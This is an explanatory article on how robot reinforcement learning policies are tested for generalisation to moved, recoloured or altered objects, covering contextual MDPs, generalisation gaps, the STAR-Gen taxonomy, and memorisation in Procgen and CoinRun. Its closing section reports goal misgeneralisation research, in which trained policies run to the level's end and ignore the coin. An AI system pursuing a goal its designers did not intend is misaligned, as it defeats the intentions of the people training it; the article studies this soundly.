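# Testing whether robot reinforcement learning generalises to moved and altered objects, and why such tests are rare

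## How is a robot trained by reinforcement learning, and what counts as testing it on something new?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In robotics, the learned program is called a policy, and it turns what the robot observes into actions. Engineers train policies to pick up cubes, open drawers, insert pegs and walk.

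A policy that lifts a cube every time in the scenes it was trained on may miss when the cube is ten centimetres further left, or is blue instead of red. Generalisation means success under conditions that training did not include, and researchers use the word for tests of very different difficulty.

### The loop of observation, action, reward and reset

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, splits the reinforcement learning problem into an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will, including the robot's own motors and linkages. At each time step the agent receives a representation of the current state and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. For an arm that picks and places objects, the chapter suggests motor voltages as the actions, the latest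 joint angles and velocities as the state, and a reward of +1 for each object placed, with a small penalty for jerky motion.

Learning aims to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards from the next step to the final step T:

G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

At step T the episode ends and the environment resets, either to a standard starting state or to one drawn at random from a standard distribution. This choice determines how varied the policy's training is.

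ManiSkill, an open-source robot simulator with a library of ready-made tasks, shows each part of the loop in code. In its cube-picking task, *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* resets the scene by placing a red cube flat on a table at a random position and angle and choosing a random target point in the air. A companion file, *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube_cfgs*, gives the default arm a cube 4 cm wide, a 20 by 20 cm square in which the cube may start, and a target up to 30 cm above the cube's starting height. Part of the reward is 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres from gripper to cube. This term is about 0.24 at 20 cm and 0.90 at 2 cm, so the policy is rewarded for getting closer well before it lifts anything. A grasp adds 1, further terms reward carrying the cube to the target and holding still, and the reward for success is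 5. An attempt succeeds when the cube is within 2.5 cm of the target and the arm is nearly motionless, and it times out after 50 steps.

### Benchmarks and simulators

A benchmark is a set of tasks like this one, with a reset rule, an automatic success check and a reported average, used to compare methods. The average is usually the success rate, which is the share of rollouts that complete the task. A rollout is one attempt, from reset to success or time-out. *ManiSkill2* (2023), an earlier version of the same library, prescribes 100 rollouts of cube picking in each of two evaluation stages, with different starting positions of the arm and the cube. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that such a score measures success under one fixed evaluation setup, although researchers routinely treat it as evidence of general skill.

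Many of these benchmarks run in simulation, in large part because a physical robot's task has to be reset by hand, for example by putting the cube back. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that if a reset fails and nobody notices, the next rollout starts from an unintended state and enters the results under the wrong label. Practice on hardware also uses up robot time, wears out parts and takes human attention, all of which *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) sets out to measure. Researchers have found partial ways round these problems. One group whose work that paper reviews trained a robotic hand for over 60 hours without human resets by choosing tasks that could reset one another.

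In a simulator, a reset takes almost no time or effort. Tao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *ManiSkill3*, report more than 30,000 simulated and rendered frames per second on some tasks, which cuts the training of a camera-based cube-picking policy from hours to minutes. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses these easy resets to automatically generate a very wide range of starting situations, because ordinary RL stops improving when training keeps revisiting the same narrow set of states. The resulting policies ran on a real robot with no further training.

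Simulated scenes differ from real ones in friction, lighting and camera angle. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means training on deliberately varied simulated scenes so that the policy tolerates variation. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the hope that the training variation will be wide enough to cover the test conditions. They add that heavier randomisation makes learning harder and much less sample-efficient, and that the method works best when the designer knows in advance what will vary. Tao and colleagues used RL to train policies for cube picking in a randomised simulated copy of their laboratory setup. On the real robot, the policies succeeded in 91.6 percent of attempts, averaged over three training runs.

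### Other kinds of training that use the same benchmarks

A policy can also be trained by imitation learning, which uses no reward. A person or a script demonstrates the task, and the policy learns to reproduce the demonstrated action from the observation that went with it. According to *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (2025), a persistent difficulty is that deployment conditions are typically far broader than those covered by any finite set of demonstrations.

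A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "stack the red block on the green one", and outputs robot actions. According to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), developers generally train these models by imitation.

RL fine-tuning continues training an existing policy through trial and error, often using only task success or failure as the reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) defines it alongside supervised fine-tuning, which trains a VLA to match an expert's actions more closely. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned VLAs on real robots and recorded 30 successes in 30 attempts on every task they evaluated, after an average of only 19.1 minutes of robot data.

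Researchers now evaluate all of these methods on the same tests. *π_RL* (2025), a framework for RL fine-tuning, reports results on ManiSkill and on LIBERO, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks also used to test imitation-trained models. A reader therefore cannot tell from the benchmark's name which kind of training produced a success rate in a comparison table.

### Contexts, zero-shot transfer and the generalisation gap

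To call a test "new", we have to specify what could have been different. Kirk and colleagues do this with the contextual Markov decision process (contextual MDP), which Hallak and others introduced in 2015. A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of the loop already described. The contextual version adds a context, c, which is everything fixed at the start of a rollout that defines the variant of the task. For the cube, this might be its starting position, its colour and the lighting.

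Kirk and colleagues write the whole object as a tuple:

(S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c))

S′ is the set of states, which describe what can change during a rollout, such as joint angles and the cube's current position. A is the set of actions and O the set of possible observations. R is the reward function, T gives the probabilities of the next state, and φ maps a state and a context to what the policy observes, for example a camera image. C is the set of all contexts. The last two terms are the probability of each starting state given the context, and the probability of each context. T gives zero probability to any change of context within a rollout, so the cube's starting position is part of the context, while its position halfway through the lift is part of the state.

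The policy trains on contexts from one subset of C, called C_train, and the tester measures it on contexts from another, C_test. Zero-shot policy transfer is the problem of maximising the average return on C_test after a limited amount of practice on C_train alone. "Zero-shot" means that the policy gets no further training on the test contexts and no data from them beforehand. It may still adjust within a single rollout, for instance by using a memory of what it has just observed. Fine-tuning on a real robot, as Dong and colleagues do, does not meet this definition when the test scene is also the practice scene. A perfect score there is evidence that the policy is reliable in that scene, which is useful but different from zero-shot transfer.

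*Before We Adapt* (2026) describes this formalism as the model behind most work on the problem. In Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels, C_train is 200 training levels and C_test is the full range of levels. Researchers choose the contexts differently. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) draw training and test contexts from one distribution and let the context alter only the starting state. Kirk and colleagues restrict neither the distribution nor what the context can alter, so C_test may differ greatly from anything in training.

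Write J(π, C) for the average return of a policy π over the contexts in C. The generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test)

The gap between training and test performance can mislead on its own. Suppose a rollout earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that J is the success rate. A policy that always closes its gripper on empty air succeeds in 0 of 100 training contexts and 0 of 100 test contexts, so its gap is 0, the same as a flawless policy's. A policy that succeeds in 95 training contexts and 70 test contexts is clearly better than the first, but its gap is 25 points. The gap can also mislead if the test positions happen to be easy ones close to the arm. A policy might then score 80 in training and 85 in the test, a gap of −5 that has nothing to do with generalisation.

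For these reasons Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods first by test performance in a specific setting, with the gap as a supplement. They note that someone taking an algorithm into a new setting may prefer a slightly lower test score with a small gap, because its performance there is less likely to differ much from what it was in training.

### Four tests that all go by the name of generalisation

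The gap is always zero when C_train and C_test are identical, so a test designer has to decide how far apart the two sets should be. Papers use at least four approaches. For example, a designer might train a policy on 50 cube positions scattered at random over the 20 cm square, avoiding a 6 cm patch in the middle.

| Test | Where the cube stands in the test | Distance to the nearest training position |
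|---|---|---|
| Same contexts again | On one of the 50 training positions | None |
| Fresh samples from the training range | At a new random point in the square, outside the patch | Between 1 and 2 cm on average |
| Held-out values inside the range | In the middle of the empty patch | At least 3 cm |
| Values outside the range | 5 cm beyond the edge of the square | At least 5 cm |

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, ran a similar physical experiment using imitation learning. They trained a diffusion policy, a network that starts with a random movement and removes noise from it in steps, to grasp a cup. The training data had one demonstration at each of 30 evenly spaced cup positions, with an empty square in the middle. They then put the cup back on the training positions, placed it between them, slid it through the empty square, and slid it out of the fixed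 camera's view.

In every case the policy nearly copied one of its 30 training movements. He and colleagues measured this with a similarity score that equals 1 for an exact replay and 0.5 for a movement halfway between the two closest training movements, and the scores they show are close to 1. The score measures copying, not success, and a copied movement may still grasp a cup that is a centimetre from its training position. A policy that cannot compute a new movement could therefore do well on new samples from the training range, and only tests at larger distances would reveal the problem. Thirty demonstrations is very little data, though, and He and colleagues expect that much larger datasets may bring true generalisation over movements.

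When a simulator places the object at a new random position at every reset, as in ManiSkill's cube task, training covers the square of possible positions densely and almost never repeats one. Testing on new random seeds therefore tests the robot on fresh samples from the same square. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test that rules out little more than memorisation, but they want it to be the standard minimum in RL because researchers used to test in the same environment they trained in.

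A robot's score on newly sampled starting states can depend on which part of the training range they come from. When Jiang and colleagues redrew the starting states of the LIBERO benchmark with its own generator, the success rates of three vision-language-action models (VLAs) changed by less than one percentage point. CALVIN, a benchmark that scores chains of five tabletop tasks, starts its blocks anywhere within a range during training but at the same fixed poses in every official test. When Jiang and colleagues drew the test poses from the whole training range, and none from outside it, X-VLA, a model trained on demonstrations, completed an average of 3.14 tasks instead of 4.17.

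Held-out values are easier to define for positions, which can be ordered and measured by distance, than for textures. *EBench* (2026), a simulated benchmark for mobile robots, generates training and test scenes with the same software and the same kinds of variation, but takes their textures and objects from two pools with no overlap. Under the definitions of Kirk and colleagues, any unseen texture is outside the training range, because an unordered variable has no values "between" others. A reader could still call this a test inside the range, since one process made both pools.

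If training includes off-centre cubes and rotated cubes, but never a cube that is both, then an off-centre, rotated cube combines a position and a rotation that the robot has seen only separately. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a separate case, combinatorial interpolation, and rank it as harder than interpolation along one variable.

Papers use "out-of-distribution" for different tests, so the label alone does not show which test a paper ran. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call a test interpolation when its values fall within the limits of the training values and extrapolation when they all fall outside. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) equates interpolation with "in-distribution" and extrapolation with "out-of-distribution".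 He and colleagues label the empty square in the middle of their table out-of-distribution, although cups stood on every side of it in training. The plainest usage is to call contexts outside the training range out-of-distribution and those within it in-distribution.

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by stating both the training range and the test range. *IMBench* (2026) lists what training contained and what the test changes for each task: a row of dominoes aligned with the table's axes in training stands at 45 degrees in the test, and a target hidden under one lid gets two or three more lids on top. These tests are designed to lie outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard RL methods to pass such tests, since training doesn't determine the right behaviour for values it never included. To pass, a method would need something more, such as experience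 from related tasks, assumptions built into the network, or adaptation during the rollout.

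## Why are moving an object and recolouring it two different tests?

The four tests above changed only the cube's position. Such a change tests whether the policy adjusts its actions correctly, since a cube placed ten centimetres further left requires the gripper to reach ten centimetres further left. A change in appearance, such as painting the red cube blue without moving it, tests whether the policy keeps its actions the same, since the gripper should move exactly as it did before.

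Mathematics has a word for each. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On-Robot Learning With Equivariant Models*, define them with a function f, an input x and a change g:

f(gx) = f(x)  (invariance)

f(gx) = g f(x)  (equivariance)

An invariant policy f gives the same output when its observation x changes, while an equivariant policy's output changes correspondingly with x.

Wang and colleagues train physical arms by RL, using a system that handles recolouring and rotation in different ways. The arm observes its workspace as a top-down depth image, which records distances but not colours, so painting a block doesn't change the input. They designed the network so that turning the image by 90 degrees turns the horizontal part of the gripper's movement by the same angle, while the vertical movement, wrist rotation and finger opening stay the same. After about 45 minutes of practice, the arm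 picked up a block in all 50 attempts.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a stricter definition for changes to the image. A transformation is "optimality-invariant" if it preserves both the policy and the expected return from every state and action. Changing the background colour usually meets this definition, but moving the cube does not, because the robot takes longer to reach a more distant cube and earns less reward on the way.

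The contextual MDP also separates the two changes. Moving the cube changes the distribution of starting states, p(s′|c), while recolouring it changes the observation function, φ. Kirk and colleagues sort benchmarks by whether the context varies the starting state, the observation, the physics or the reward.

### The STAR-Gen taxonomy

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort changes by their effect on what a policy takes in and puts out. Their classification, STAR-Gen, starts from a base task such as "put carrot on plate" and makes one change to it, which they call a perturbation. The perturbation is

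- visual if the distribution of the first camera image changes,
- semantic if the written instruction changes,
- behavioural if an expert policy, meaning one that completes the task, would change its actions.

A perturbation can have more than one of these labels, so there are seven possible combinations. Within these combinations, Gao and colleagues group similar changes into 22 axes. The table shows where the changes most relevant here belong.

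| Change to the task | Labels | STAR-Gen axis |
|---|---|---|
| New colour for the carrot or the plate | Visual | Visual task object |
| New surface colour, or an extra object that is out of the way | Visual | Visual scene |
| Camera in a new position, or a partly blocked view | Visual | Viewpoint |
| Carrot or plate in a new position or at a new angle | Visual and behavioural | Object poses |
| Clutter that affects the movement, or a higher or lower surface | Visual and behavioural | Interacting scene |
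| Carrot of a different size or shape | Visual and behavioural | Morphed objects |
| Same-looking object with a different mass or friction | Behavioural | Hidden object |
| New colour for an object that the instruction identifies by colour | Visual and semantic | New object property |

Moving an object counts as a visual change as well as a behavioural one, because the camera sees the object in a new place. A policy that misses a moved carrot may have failed to locate it, or may have located it but failed to produce a new movement. The success rate alone does not show which fault occurred.

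Gao and colleagues consider the seven combinations exhaustive for policies that take images and text, but they describe the axes themselves as subjective. The categories do seem to reflect real differences, because in their robot trials, success rates on axes from different categories were almost uncorrelated across models.

STAR-Gen does not measure how large a change is. A carrot moved one millimetre gets the same label as one moved twenty centimetres, although the old movement would probably still work for the first. Gao and colleagues suggest that future work could measure the size of a change, for example by comparing the old and new movements with dynamic time warping, an algorithm that aligns two sequences running at different speeds.

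### A replayed grasp that ignores the object

Suppose a policy ignores its camera and replays one recorded grasp aimed at a fixed point on the table. The grasp works if the cube is within 2 cm of that point, both left to right and front to back. If the cube starts at a random position in a 4 cm square centred on that point, the policy always succeeds.

Now let the cube start anywhere in a 20 cm square, as in ManiSkill's cube task. The grasp still covers only a 4 cm square, so the success rate is

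(4 × 4) / (20 × 20) = 16 / 400 = 4 percent

No blind policy can do better in a single attempt. If the test uses only positions outside the small square, the success rate is zero.

Recolouring the cube has no effect on this policy. It succeeds 100 percent of the time in the small square with a red, blue or striped cube under any lighting, and 4 percent of the time in the large square with any of these cubes. Its generalisation gap for colour is therefore zero in both squares.

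An average over both kinds of change can hide this failure. Imagine a benchmark with five equally weighted tests: new object colours, new textures, new lighting and new backgrounds, all with the cube in the small square, and then new positions across the large square. The blind policy averages

(4 × 100 + 4) / 5 = 80.8 percent

A second policy that finds the cube with its camera and succeeds 80 percent of the time in every test has a lower average than the blind one. A policy that reaches for anything red could succeed at every position and fail with every other colour. With one colour test and one position test, this policy would average 50 percent and the blind one 52, although they fail for opposite reasons and need different repairs.

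The remedy is to report results for each kind of change separately. *An Evaluation Framework for Compositional, Semantic, and Spatial Generalization in Robotics* does this with MESA, which has one test suite for familiar conditions and one each for new spatial configurations, new object instances, new object categories and new combinations of subtasks.

Real replays are less reliable than the one in the example. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, replays each accepted demonstration in simulation from its recorded starting state, with nothing changed. Of 4,112 replays, 3,222 (78 percent) succeeded. The rate was 98 percent for opening and closing things but 65 percent for insertion and assembly, where small deviations matter more. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* found a similar weakness on physical robots.

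According to that 2025 paper, a policy that replays a trajectory cannot detect an error or adjust its course once the movement has begun.

Most trained policies depend on their camera images. When *DeRail* (2026) replaced the images with a uniform blank, every policy it evaluated fell to an average success rate of 1.9 percent or less. This result does not show what the policies use the images for. A policy could use the camera only to recognise a familiar scene and then replay the movement associated with it, much as the cup-grasping policy of He and colleagues did.

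### The principle of unchanged optimality

A low score on a changed scene counts against a policy only if some policy could have done well there. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) require benchmarks to have a single policy that is optimal in every training, validation and test environment.

Researchers in image classification take for granted that one classifier can be right about both a photograph and an altered copy, since a dog is still a dog after someone brightens or mirrors the picture. Similarly, putting random textures on the objects in a game or robot scene doesn't change the best action, so one policy can be right with or without them. Moving a cube changes where the robot should reach, but one policy can still handle both positions as long as the camera shows the cube.

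The principle fails when the best action depends on something the policy cannot observe. Irpan and Song give the example of simulated robot tasks in which gravity or friction changes between environments. In many of these tasks, the policy receives only the position and velocity of each joint at one instant, which is not enough to work out the gravity. The best action for the same observation can therefore differ between low and high gravity. Some policy still performs best on average across all the environments, but it is not the best in each one.

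The same thing can happen with placement. Suppose a cube is hidden at random under one of two identical opaque boxes, and the robot may lift only one. No policy can succeed more than 50 percent of the time, so a score of 50 percent is the best possible and is not evidence of poor generalisation.

Irpan and Song describe two fixes. The designer can add the missing quantity to the observation, for example by giving the policy the value of gravity. Or the policy can receive a history of its observations and actions and infer the quantity from how the robot responds. In the box example, this would mean allowing a second lift and letting the policy remember that the first box was empty. In the blog post *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On* (2019), Irpan writes that if you change the dynamics, you should make the change observable to the policy. Kirk and colleagues note that when the reward varies,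 the policy likewise often needs some indication of the goal.

Even when the principle is met, training may not find the policy that is optimal everywhere. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so RL favours the map. In new zoos, it may misread unfamiliar maps, and if it misreads more than 5 percent of them, looking through the windows would have been better.

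A zoo's map contains all the necessary information, but training in a few zoos is not enough to learn how to read every map. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability. They also trained an RL policy to label pictures, letting it guess until it was right. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated the same guess. For the same reason, a robot that never missed a grasp in training could fail to learn to try a different grasp after a miss.

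### When colour decides the right action

Recolouring an object leaves the right action unchanged only when the task doesn't depend on colour. Moving objects can also leave it unchanged, as a simple game in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) shows. A white block moves right and has to jump over an obstacle at exactly the right distance. The game has 286 versions, which combine 11 floor heights with 26 obstacle positions. Raising the floor shifts the block and the obstacle together on the screen, so the distance between them doesn't change and the right actions stay the same. Shifting the obstacle along the floor changes when the block has to jump.

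Agarwal and colleagues trained policies by imitation on 18 versions and tested them on the other 268. When the training versions were spread widely over the grid, a policy with standard regularisation solved 17.8 percent of the test versions. Adding RandConv, which randomly alters the colours and textures of the training images, raised this to 50.7 percent.

They then made the obstacles red or green and required the policy to jump over red ones and strike green ones. RandConv now worsened generalisation to new red obstacles, because it trains the policy to ignore colour, which the policy needs to choose the right action.

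To avoid relying on a designer's guess about which features matter, Agarwal and colleagues measure the similarity of two situations x and y by the behaviour they call for:

d*(x, y) = DIST(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ W₁(d*)(P(x), P(y))

The first term is the difference between the best actions in x and y. The second compares the situations that follow under the best policy, where P gives the probabilities of those next situations and W₁ is a standard distance between probability distributions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. If x and y differ only in an irrelevant colour, the distance is zero, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that an optimal policy stays optimal when transferred between situations at distance zero. STAR-Gen lacks a measure of size, and this distance comes close to providing one. However, computing it for a new scene requires already knowing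 the best policy there.

A policy's sensors also affect whether a test is fair. *Canonical Policy* (2025) reports that policies working from colourless point clouds (sets of 3D points on the surfaces of objects) held up much better than image-based policies when objects changed appearance. The same policies could not learn to jump over red obstacles and strike green ones of the same shape, because they could not tell the two apart. A test that satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality for a robot with a colour camera can therefore violate it for a robot without one.

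Colour can also matter because of the instruction. Gao and colleagues give the example of "pick up the purple cup". If the cup becomes blue, the instruction has to become "pick up the blue cup", so STAR-Gen labels the change both visual and semantic. If the designer recolours the cup but leaves the instruction unchanged, the robot is told to pick up a purple cup that isn't there, and we learn little about its vision if it fails.

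### Clutter, object size and camera position

Some changes, such as adding extra objects, are hard to classify. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) treats extra objects, lighting and camera angle as changes that affect only the observation and that the policy should ignore. Under STAR-Gen, a mug in the far corner of the table is a visual change, but a mug between the gripper and the cube is also a behavioural one because the arm has to go around it. If a benchmark reports success "with distractors", readers can't tell which ability it tested unless it states where the distractors were.

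Object size is also difficult to classify. STAR-Gen counts any change of size or shape as both visual and behavioural, while *Canonical Policy* includes changes of shape in its tests of appearance. The effect of a size change depends on the gripper. Fingers that close until they touch something can grasp a cube slightly wider than the one in training with the same command, but a cube wider than the open gripper needs a different strategy. *EquiBot* (2024), an imitation learning method, uses a network whose output movements scale, shift and rotate with the object. It generalises to new sizes, positions and orientations, but its design does not cover distortions of an object's shape or changes in how several objects are arranged relative to one another.

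A moved camera is the hardest case because moving it to the right shifts the cube left in the image, much as if the cube itself had moved left. The robot's movements should change only if the cube has moved. To tell which has happened, the robot needs a reference point in the image, such as its own base or the edge of the table, or separate information about where the camera is.

Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, tested this with policies trained by imitation on six simulated tasks. Each task had a version where the robot stood in a fixed place relative to the table and floor, and another where the robot and table were placed randomly, so the background no longer revealed the camera's position. A policy called ACT, which predicts several actions at a time, did worse in the random version of all six tasks. Giving policies the camera's position and angle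 improved all three types tested on every task. ACT's success rate at lifting, for example, rose from 33.6 to 60.6 percent. This is the first of Irpan and Song's repairs, adding the missing information to the observation.

Whether a policy counts as invariant to a change depends on how it expresses its actions. *Pix2Act* (2026) describes a policy that marks its planned movement as points in each camera's image. When a camera moves, the points in its image have to move too, so this output is equivariant. The system then combines the views to compute a movement in 3D space, which is invariant because it stays the same when the camera moves. In the paper's real-world experiments, shaking one of the cameras during the task did not affect performance.

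## What did games with generated levels show?

Much of the practice of testing policies on held-out contexts comes from video games, where a program can build thousands of new levels with almost no effort. Researchers trained these policies by RL, mostly from screen pixels.

### Training and testing in one environment

For years, RL researchers compared algorithms mainly on Atari 2600 games and on simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Kirk and colleagues point out that these benchmarks evaluate a policy in the same environment it trained in. The resulting policies do badly after slight changes to the environment, and often fail when only the random seed for the starting state changes.

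A high Atari score did not necessarily show that a program could react to the game. The games originally ran the same way every time, so a fixed list of button presses always produced the same result. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) describes a program called Brute that searched for such lists without looking at the state of the game. It beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

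Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues had already named the general problem in their 2011 paper, *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. Evaluation overfitting means that an algorithm does well in an evaluation but not across the conditions it is meant for (the target distribution). They were more concerned with overfitting by the researcher than by the policy, because anyone with a simulator can try unlimited settings until an algorithm suits one benchmark. In the extreme case, a program that stores the best policy for Mountain Car, a classic exercise in which a weak car has to get up a hill, would outscore every program that learns.

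As a remedy, they proposed drawing each test environment at random from a stated distribution:

G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩

G consists of a set of environments, Θ, and a distribution, μ, that gives the probability of each. For example, a simulated helicopter might have to hover in wind whose speed differs in every trial. Whoever chooses G has to state how general the algorithm should be. Specialising in the target distribution counts as fitting, which is desirable even if that distribution is narrow. By this standard, a robot arm that will only ever take parts from one fixed tray loses nothing by specialising in that tray.

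Zhang and colleagues showed that RL policies can memorise when a simulator supplies fresh data from the same few levels. Seven years earlier, Whiteson and colleagues had considered memorised data a minor problem in RL because a simulator supplies fresh data for every evaluation.

### Memorised mazes

Zhang and colleagues built small mazes in which a policy collects objects that earn it points and avoids objects that lose it points. A random seed determines each maze, and the best possible score is always 2.1. They trained policies on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on mazes from a separate pool. In the simplest kind of maze, the best policies scored 2.1 in training at all four training set sizes, but on new mazes they scored −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 respectively. The training score therefore did not show how well a policy would do on new mazes.

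The researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random in the training mazes, so that nothing learned in one maze could help in another. Policies trained on up to 1,000 of these mazes still earned about 2.0 in training by memorising them, but scored below zero on new mazes.

Atari researchers had tried to catch memorisation by adding noise to the evaluation. With "sticky actions", for example, the game sometimes repeats the previous button press instead of executing the new one. This exposes Brute, whose lists of moves stop working after one wrong move, but it did not expose the policies that Zhang and colleagues had trained on only 10 mazes. Those policies kept high scores on their own mazes under sticky actions, random starting positions or both, but did badly on new mazes. Testing with small disturbances to a familiar scene therefore can't replace testing on a new scene.

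The type of network also mattered. A convolutional network applies the same filters to every part of an image, so it processes an object in much the same way wherever it appears, while a fully connected network has separate connections for each position. After training on 1,000 mazes, convolutional policies scored 2.0 on new mazes and fully connected ones scored 1.6, although both had near-perfect training scores.

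Other researchers found similar overfitting. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), policies trained on fixed levels of 2D arcade games appeared to memorise sequences of actions. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Amy Zhang studied tasks with continuous actions, which are closer to robotics, and saw more overfitting when the observations came from natural images.

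### CoinRun and Procgen

One early benchmark split the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into training and test sets, but it had so few training levels that policies struggled to generalise and progress was hard to measure. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) avoided this shortage in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* by using procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds each level from a random seed.

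In their game, CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin is at the far right. Obstacles and enemies lie between them, and touching one kills the character. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

Cobbe and colleagues trained policies on nine sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to an unlimited supply. Each policy trained for 256 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. They repeated the experiment five times and averaged each score over 10,000 rollouts, with no further training on the test levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by the deeper of their two main networks.

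| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved in the test | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on the game. In a second game, where the policy sees only a small patch of a random maze, the gap was still almost 12 points after training on 16,000 levels and closed at about 128,000.

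With 500 CoinRun training levels, several standard remedies for overfitting narrowed the gap between performance on those levels and on new ones. One was data augmentation, which here meant covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles. Replacing some of the policy's actions with random ones during training helped more than any of these remedies. Sticky actions and random starts had helped only a little in the mazes of Zhang and colleagues, and Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit of randomness to vary substantially between environments.

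*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extends CoinRun into Procgen, a suite of 16 games. A generator controls each game's layout and artwork, and where and when objects appear. On the hard setting, researchers train agents on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor. On the easy setting, they train agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about 3 hours. Both settings test agents on levels drawn from the full distribution.

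The policies strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on only 500 because generalisation begins near that number, which leaves room for a better method to show an improvement.

The researchers also imitated the Atari setup by always presenting the levels in the same order, with each rollout starting at level one and ending at the first failure. Policies learned to get through the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the same policies had learned almost nothing general about the game.

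Whiteson and colleagues had recommended that contests use secret tests, in which designers never see the test environments. A competition in 2020 came close to this. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), entrants could tune their algorithms on the 16 public games but not on four extra games that the organisers created and kept for the final evaluation.

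### The coin that moved

A policy can pass the Procgen test on thousands of unseen CoinRun levels without having learned to look for the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by moving the coin. They trained policies with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the policies on levels where the coin was at a random spot the character could reach.

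The policies still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the policy keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue a goal the designer did not intend. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the character dies or gets stuck.

The raw score can be misleading because the coin often lies on the way, so a policy can collect it without seeking it. A follow-up paper, also titled *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard policy with the same number of levels and steps, and it collected the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels. A simple program that only moved right, jumping at random, collected it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may come from the trained policy's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues included a similar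 baseline by calculating how often a policy would run into an invisible coin, and their policies did slightly better.

They then trained further policies with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels (2,000 out of 100,000) made the policies much better at pursuing moved coins, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a policy trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level also collected coins in the other 80 percent.

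The coin experiment is a placement test. Only the starting state changes, while the coin's appearance and reward stay the same. The test is fair because a policy that heads for the coin whenever it is visible would do well in both training and test levels. In training, the coin was always in the same position relative to the end of the level, so every other position is out-of-distribution.

The CoinRun policy relies heavily on visual input, unlike the blind replayed grasp in the earlier example, but it ignores the coin. A robot policy could similarly avoid clutter and still reach for the place where the cube always stood in training.

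In the training levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level would come at the same moment, so a policy that pursues either goal gets the same feedback. Adding more levels of the same kind cannot separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues trained on ten times as many levels as Procgen's policies had needed to close the gap between training and test performance, and the problem remained. Held-out levels from the same generator cannot reveal the problem either, because their coins are also at the end.

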